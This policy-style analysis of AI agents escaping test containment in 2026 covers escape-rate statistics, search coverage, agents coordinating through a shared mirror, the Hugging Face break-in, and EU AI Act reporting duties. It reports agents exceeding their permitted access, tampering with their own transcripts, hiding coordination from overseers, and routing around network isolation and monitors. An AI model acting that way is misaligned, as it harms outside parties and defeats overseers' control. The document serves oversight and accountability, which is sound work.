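Suppose that every run has the same probability p of ending in an escape and that the runs are independent, so that what happens in one does not affect another. The probability of seeing no escapes in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true escape rate were any higher, such a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives:

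p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Ten runs without an escape rule out only escape rates above about 26%, while 122 such runs rule out rates above about 2.4%. A developer needs about 3,000 to rule out rates above one in 1,000.

AISI's July test shows that a small number of clean runs proves little. Five of its seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 6.6% on their average rate. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, or about 2.9%, so the data do not show that those five models were safer. They were tested less. If the 44 runs were spread evenly, each model had about nine, and the upper bound for a single model would be about 28%.

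The bound also applies only to runs like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set. If the developer uses a stronger model, allows more time or changes a network setting, it has to start counting again.

### Why two published rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first search found six escapes in 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but this doesn't mean its containment was 1,900 times worse.

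AISI's figure comes from one evaluation on two simulated networks, while Anthropic's covers a large collection of cyber evaluations. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas an unknown number of Anthropic's did. Anthropic's definition required a break-in, and AISI's did not.

The searches also differed. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of runs, whereas Anthropic relied on AI agents to search a collection more than a thousand times larger. Any of these differences could change the rates a great deal, and a reader can't separate their effects from the published figures alone.

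Rates are comparable when one tester holds the conditions constant. Anthropic did this in simulated replications of a misconfigured hacking task. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviours about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside a simulation, but the rates are still better evidence of a difference between models than any comparison of Anthropic's July count with AISI's.

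### Escapes that the search misses

An observed escape rate includes only the escapes that somebody found. If a search finds a share s of all escapes, the estimated true rate is the observed rate divided by s. For example, if AISI's review had found only half of the runs with unsanctioned actions, the true rate would be about 20 of 122, or 16%.

When the search finds no escapes, dividing by s leaves the estimate at zero. The upper bound must also be divided by s, which increases it. For 122 runs with no detected escape and a search that finds half of all escapes, the bound rises from 2.4% to about 4.9%.

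Nobody knows how many escapes a search has missed. Anthropic's first search found six of the seven escaping runs known today, so its s was at most 86%. Its much wider second search found all four known incidents again, but four is a very small sample. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

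A developer can measure s more directly by planting transcripts of staged escapes among the real transcripts and counting how many the search flags. It can also estimate how many escapes were missed by comparing two different searches. Suppose a search of transcripts finds eight escapes, a search of network logs finds six, and four appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two searches together found 10, so both probably missed about two. This estimate assumes the searches miss escapes independently. If both tend to miss the same hard-to-detect escapes, the true total is higher.

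The investigation of the Hugging Face attack included a check of this kind. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked for the run that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

But a search of the right transcripts can still miss what is in them. When METR used AI models to look for agents that had tampered with their own transcripts, the models found 96 cases but missed several that the investigators already knew about. Developers should therefore disclose which records they searched, what they searched for, how much of them a person read, and how the search performed on known cases.

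### When runs affect one another

The upper bound assumes that the runs are independent, and this assumption failed badly in OpenAI's July test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another, but they shared a package mirror. One agent used the mirror to set up a message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 took part in total. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

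One agent's discovery made escape much more likely for all the others, so these 700 containment failures were not independent. Clean runs on a shared service are not independent either, and 700 of them may show only that no agent has yet made a discovery that would let the others escape.

Suppose that runs share a service in batches of ten, and that either all the runs in a batch escape or none do. Then 122 clean runs provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 2.4% to about 22%. If all 122 runs share one service in this way, they amount to a single trial, and the bound is 95%. Real runs usually affect one another less than this, so the correct bound lies between the one for independent runs and the one for batches that escape together. A reader can calculate this range if the developer reports the number of batches as well as the number of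 runs.

Runs can also be linked through the outside world. AISI's agents worked in virtual machines, but one left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. A shared fault can also link runs whose agents never communicate. Four of Anthropic's seven known escaping runs came from one evaluation and attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target.

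### Published measurements of the ability to escape

If a model lacks the skill to escape, its clean record is also weak evidence that the same environment would contain a stronger one.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures this ability directly. An agent tries to break out of a container with a deliberate weakness, such as wrong settings, excessive permissions or a flaw in the operating system's kernel. The container is inside a second sandbox with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escapes is still contained. The flag it must find is in that outer sandbox.

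Marchand and colleagues later updated the paper because Claude Mythos Preview saturates the benchmark, meaning that it scores too high for the test to measure further improvement. Developers should therefore assume that a model of this strength can exploit the known kinds of container weakness. The result doesn't show that it could escape a well-configured environment, or how often a model would try to escape without being asked.

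Simulations are better suited to measuring how often a model would try. In September, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Other researchers have tested the environment instead of the model. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks an open-source AI safety testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. A developer that ran this kind of check on its own configuration could publish the result next to its count of escapes.

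Common rules for reporting evaluations are still being developed. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul to continue outlining international best practice. In October AISI set out its own view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It has released two open-source tools for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. A developer that used such a tool could publish the settings it used, so that somebody with access to the transcripts could repeat the search. The search can be repeated only if the transcripts still exist, and GovAI recommends that reporting rules specify which data developers must preserve.

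### A disclosure for an invented test

The company, test and figures in this example are invented. It gives two upper bounds because the runs in each batch shared a service, and it corrects both for escapes the search may have missed.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Example Lab built and ran it. An outside contractor tested all connections the day before the first run. |
| Outside connections | A package mirror that can reach two public package sites. Example Lab opened this connection deliberately and last reviewed the decision two days before the test. |
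| Shared services | Each batch of 10 runs shared one mirror. Every batch got a new one. |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off, safety training on. |
| Instructions | The prompt named the target, prohibited action against any other system, and described the mirror as the only outside connection. Of 400 tasks, 380 have a known solution. |
| Monitoring | A live network monitor ran for 99% of the time and could block traffic. In two drills, staff stopped the run 4 and 7 minutes after a staged escape began. |
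| Runs | 600 runs of one model in 60 batches, up to 8 hours each, 3,900 hours in total. |
| Search | Software scanned all transcripts and network logs. Staff read the 45 runs it flagged and 50 others chosen at random. The search found 18 of 20 planted escapes, so s is about 90%. |
| Records | Example Lab will keep all transcripts and network logs for two years. |
| Definition of an escape | Any contact with a system other than the target, the mirror and the two package sites. |
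| Attempts | 14 runs tried to contact other systems. None succeeded. |
| Near misses | One. A faulty firewall rule left an outside address reachable for six hours, but no agent contacted it. |
| Escapes | None found. |
| Harm | None found. The logs show no contact with any outside party except the two package sites. |
| 95% upper bound on the escape rate | About 0.6% if all runs were independent. About 5.4% if the runs in each batch escape together or not at all. |

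## What developers disclose by their own choice

Developers publish a system card, which reports on a model's tests, only when they release the model. Containment disclosures made only in system cards could therefore miss models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Release documents and safety frameworks

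Developers also publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage the most serious risks. OpenAI has two. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. This second framework covers models that the company has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. That might include a prototype that escapes from a test, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

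Companies' system cards also vary widely in what they disclose. Most of the public cases in METR's list of agent incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, and none came from Google's or Meta's. A reader who judged the companies by these documents would think worst of Anthropic because it disclosed the most, which puts candid companies at a disadvantage when disclosure is voluntary.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack

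Developers have revealed much more about containment after something went wrong. OpenAI's August technical report is more than 30 pages long and contains many of the details that a containment disclosure needs. OpenAI names two openings in its test environment, the package mirror and a cache through which some workloads could read web pages, and explains which safeguards were off. It also describes the damage in detail, including that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster.

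The report is especially useful on failed attempts and early signs. Its timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the mirror. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get onto the internet through the mirror. Four days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a missing file, and agents that found such notes began adding their own. None of this harmed anyone outside OpenAI, but it would have been a valuable warning to any other developer with a shared mirror.

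OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Other companies that use the test can respond by removing the unsolved tasks or watching runs on them more closely.

OpenAI's report gives no total number of runs and no escape rate. One chart shows the model probing its surroundings more and more often during training, but the chart covers only part of one training run. OpenAI limits the report to technical lessons and says that it is reviewing its response to alignment incidents separately. The report therefore doesn't explain why on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alarm of 27 June, though it discloses that they did.

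Only OpenAI can check some of the report's claims. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity, and the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. As with Anthropic's new monitors, the developer already knew what it was looking for, and a replay can't show how staff would have responded to the alert.

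Anthropic's report on its own incidents quantifies them better because it gives the number of runs searched. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls the report comprehensive.

### Regular reports of misbehaviour

On 16 September OpenAI began a series of reports on misalignment, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern. The series covers development, testing and deployment, so it can include near misses and models that OpenAI never releases.

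Several of the first six reports concern containment, although not in cyber evaluations. In one, a group of agents were told to use only local files, but one agent uploaded a workbook to a public hosting service so that the others could fetch it. In another, a model found an exposed key on the internet and used it without permission.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* states that OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these. The deadlines are therefore loosest when an incident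 has affected someone outside the company, who most needs to know about it.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates when OpenAI discovered the incidents in the first batch, including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August. OpenAI published those three cases 114, 69 and 38 days after discovering them. When another model escaped on 20 September, the company published its report within eight days.

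Readers can't tell from the reports how often models escape. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases, that the first six don't cover every case it knows about, and that they don't reflect the full range of severity.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders made them public.

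OpenAI has promised to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until those criteria exist, OpenAI's staff use their own judgement to decide whether to make incidents like the wiki episode public.

### Safety cases for training

Most of these publications describe what went wrong after the fact, but a safety case is written beforehand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

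OpenAI wants to apply the idea before deployment, to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

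The guidelines ask developers to attack their own sandboxes using models from the training run, and to test every service a model could access. They also recommend a live monitor that can pause a run automatically, and storage that prevents anyone from altering transcripts later. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

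The escape of 20 September shows why a written argument is useful. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes it, drawing on OpenAI's own report. A model in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its sandbox was supposed to keep it off the internet. The model found that it could still reach the service that turns domain names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Most of the answers it got were no help.

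OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true. The monitor flagged this run within 15 minutes, but it had underrated other internet requests. A separate detector for unusual traffic of this type had been set to ignore the environment where the run took place.

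A reader can learn more from these assumptions than from a statement that the environment was "highly isolated", because each one is specific enough to turn out wrong. But OpenAI published them after the escape, and only in summary. If it had published them before the run, an outsider could have asked which network services the model could still reach.

The same incident tested OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule applies to all tool-using reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably covered this run. A person began reviewing the alert after three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and there was confusion about whether to end the run. The run continued for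 about two and a half hours after the alert.

In November OpenAI announced a control that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This addresses the failed automatic stop but not the confusion, since the 35 seconds begin only once a person or system has decided to stop the model.

### The publications compared

OpenAI has continued to publish details of its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new design and what OpenAI's own agents found when they attacked it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Google and Meta have said much less about their models' escapes.

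| Date in 2026 | Developer | Publication | What it discloses about containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Which released and internal models its legal framework covers |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Incident investigation | Three incidents, six escaping runs among 141,006, and the mistaken internet connection behind them |
| 5 August | Meta | Confirmation after a press report | That its model had hacked another company during a test |
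| 26 August | OpenAI | Technical report on the Hugging Face attack | Network openings, missing safeguards, failed attempts, missed alarms and damage. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour separately |
| September | Anthropic | Results of the wider search | A fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts |
| 16 September | OpenAI | First six misalignment reports | Individual cases, some involving unauthorised uploads or contact between isolated agents |
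| 18 September | Google | Statement after a newspaper's questions | That Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Google withheld their names and the version of Gemini |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Guidelines on safety cases | Recommended safeguards for training, and how to investigate incidents |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Description of its new training environment | The layers of isolation, and weaknesses that its own agents found |
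| 18 November | OpenAI | Overview of risk management | No live internet during frontier training, and which safeguards it relies on at each stage |

Much of this disclosure followed the July attack. The companies would be hard to compare because Anthropic counted runs, OpenAI described its network and individual cases, and Google and Meta confirmed what journalists had already found out.

### The White House Accord

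On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

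Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. In the first layer, internal controls during training and deployment must ensure, among other things, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the behavior seen in the escapes of 2026. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

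The signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go to the board, and the quoted text does not require companies to publish them or to disclose an escape. The Accord also names no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can hire a different auditor to check different things.

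Part of this was already in place in August, when OpenAI had a board committee overseeing its safety and security practices and an internal group that assessed its safeguards. The external audit could change more, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see.

About two weeks before the signing, AI Central criticised the remedies proposed at the time, including outside audits and embedded evaluators, because none of them dealt with how companies build sandboxes or run capability tests. The objection also applies to the Accord, which sets a goal for containment without specifying how to reach it. It applies less to OpenAI's later guidelines, which describe sandboxes in some detail.

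The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Two months later, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided for themselves how, when and what to report. OpenAI published a lot in those two months, but the quoted commitments did not require it to.

### How far voluntary commitments bind

Companies can rewrite their voluntary commitments when these become hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops more capable models, and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

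The argument has some force for a pause, because a company that pauses loses its position while its rivals keep working. It has much less force for disclosure, because a developer that publishes its escape rate may suffer embarrassment or a lawsuit but doesn't have to stop training.

AiNews quotes a similar clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI makes rigorous checks first. More recently, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken the promise.

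Still, companies have taken expensive precautions without any clear legal duty to do so. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. After the escape of 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing is monitored.

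Developers have also published more than the law clearly required. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report models' escapes from containment, and that no escape so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless published long accounts of theirs. OpenAI had also disclosed failures that harmed nobody outside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, describes unexpected behaviour by a model in limited internal use and explains that the company paused access.

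This record is good evidence that some developers will voluntarily disclose a lot, but weaker evidence that they will do so early or when nobody else knows. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

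## Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that only the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can enforce the Act's rules for these models. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face three weeks before that date, when the duty already applied but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

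Lawyers, members of the European Parliament and the Commission disagree about whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test before its developer releases it.

### What Article 55 requires

The duty falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Only the most advanced of these models carry systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must come from the model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, for instance through foreseeable harm to public safety or security. The Commission lists loss of control and cyber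 offence among these risks.

The reporting duty falls on the model's provider, so AISI and Irregular had no duty to report, even though models escaped from tests that they ran or built.

Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under the reporting duty, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full, a provider must give the AI Office "and, as appropriate" national authorities the relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The provision does not set a deadline in days or mention the public or the victim.

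According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition depends on harm, so it leaves out near misses. A developer whose models escaped 50 times without serious harm would have nothing to report under it. After a serious incident, the developer has to report on that incident, but the wording does not require it to disclose the number of runs or an escape rate.

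The Commission has done little to clarify how the definition applies to these models. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents for a different group, high-risk AI systems such as those used in regulated products, and stated that the guidance did not deal with Article 55. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. In November 2025 the Commission did publish a template for Article 55 reports, with an assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

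### The Code of Practice

Most large developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's general duties into more specific commitments. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act*, while Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

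That chapter sets the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them: five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that signatories also agreed to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Meta made none of these commitments, so after its model hacked another company, its only guidance on timing was the phrase "without undue delay".

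The Code also contains an explicit commitment to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Article 55 of the AI Act requires an evaluation but does not mention outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has nevertheless said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Outside evaluators can test what a model can do without checking how the developer contained its own tests, so a developer could meet the Code's commitment without anyone examining its containment claims.

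### The definition applied to the Hugging Face attack

| Part of the definition | Facts of the attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Agents left their test environment and broke into a company's production systems | Yes |
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Agents gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster, but Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials | Probably not |
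| Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Agents reached internal datasets and collected credentials for internal messaging | Depends on whether they obtained personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents ran code on 41 production workers and copied four private code repositories | Arguable |

The answer depends on the last two rows. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a leak of personal data could qualify, but only if somebody also breached a legal obligation. OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed no property, because copying a code repository leaves the owner with the original. Hugging Face could point to the cost of the clean-up and the loss of secrecy, but the Act does not specify whether either counts as "serious harm to property".

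The Act's definition does not list a break-in as a harm in itself. The Code treats cybersecurity breaches as reportable, and the Commission apparently does too. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report on this, as the Act required. The Commission's reading makes sense for a law meant to address cyber offence, but a voluntary code can't change the definition in the Act. A company that had not signed the Code could still argue that an intrusion without serious harm to people or property falls below the threshold.

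OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July cases before the incidents became public, according to EU officials quoted in Foo (2026). OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and published the next day, so its briefing was well within five days of that discovery, provided that an informal briefing counts as a report. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July and published on 30 July, so its briefing met the deadline only if it took place by 29 July.

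These deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident, as The Next Web points out. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that its agents had made about 18,000 posts on the German wiki over two months.

### Whether the Act reaches a test

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a further obstacle. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not a general-purpose model.

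Both provisions reflect how the EU regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and that this leaves Europeans unprotected. An AFP report in The New Indian Express includes both their claim and the Commission's rejection of it. Benifei has elsewhere stressed how strong the AI Office's powers are, but the powers he listed to restrict or recall models concern those already on the EU market.

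The Commission has given different accounts of when the Act applies. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Act can be enforced from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a more cautious statement from an unnamed official, who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

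If the duties apply from the start of training, the AI Office can ask, before anything goes wrong, how a developer contains its tests. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, containment is left to the developer until it fails, and the authorities learn of the failure only afterwards.

The text of the Act gives the Commission several arguments:

- The exemption for testing does not extend to testing in the real world. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The phrase fits AISI's July test, in which the agents had open internet access, better than it fits OpenAI's, which was supposed to be sealed.
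- Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, as SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) shows.
- Providers have to notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk, so the Act does not ignore models before release.
- A company that uses a model only for internal processes can sometimes avoid having it count as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception is not available for models with systemic risk.

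None of these passages settles whether the Act covers an unreleased prototype. The word "development" appears in an article that applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those models excludes prototypes. The rule on internal use covers models that a company has built into a system and put to use, which may not include a model under test.

The Commission's position is stronger when a released model was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for it regardless of the prototype's status. The same reasoning would not apply to Anthropic's January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It is unclear whether it applies to Google's case, because Google has not named the version of Gemini involved.

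Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies. Until a court rules on it, a developer that reports an escape by an unreleased model can say the report was voluntary.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The provider must hand over documents and anything else the AI Office needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. For a containment claim, that could include a test's configuration and logs, if the Act covers the test.

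If the answers are not enough, the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

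Restricting sales has little effect on a prototype that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even for released models, a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

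Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure that press reports often give instead is the Act's cap for prohibited uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Lawfare puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq and The Next Web give 3% or €15 million for providers that withhold information or answer incompletely. Mondaq is probably right, since it traces the lower figures to Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems given to national authorities and similar bodies. If so, a developer with a large turnover would risk as large a fine for hiding an incident from the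 AI Office as for breaking the underlying rules.

### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data. By Mondaq's account, this second set is the one that went to more than 30 companies, a figure that often appears in reports about AI safety.

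On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of the two companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report without having verified it, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

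These reports may describe the August requests rather than new ones. Virkkunen listed the same topics in October: security, external evaluation and monitoring. Under security, the AI Office had asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Answering that question requires a claim about containment, but not necessarily disclosure of the configuration behind it.

The letters' legal force is also unclear. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission has not disclosed which it used. At least under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

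The AI Office asked specifically about the incidents on 6 November, more than three months after OpenAI and Anthropic published their first accounts. Virkkunen announced this to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that the Office asked how many incidents there were, which kinds occurred in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies changed their practices afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

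Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had to ask for a count because the separate incident reports had not provided one.

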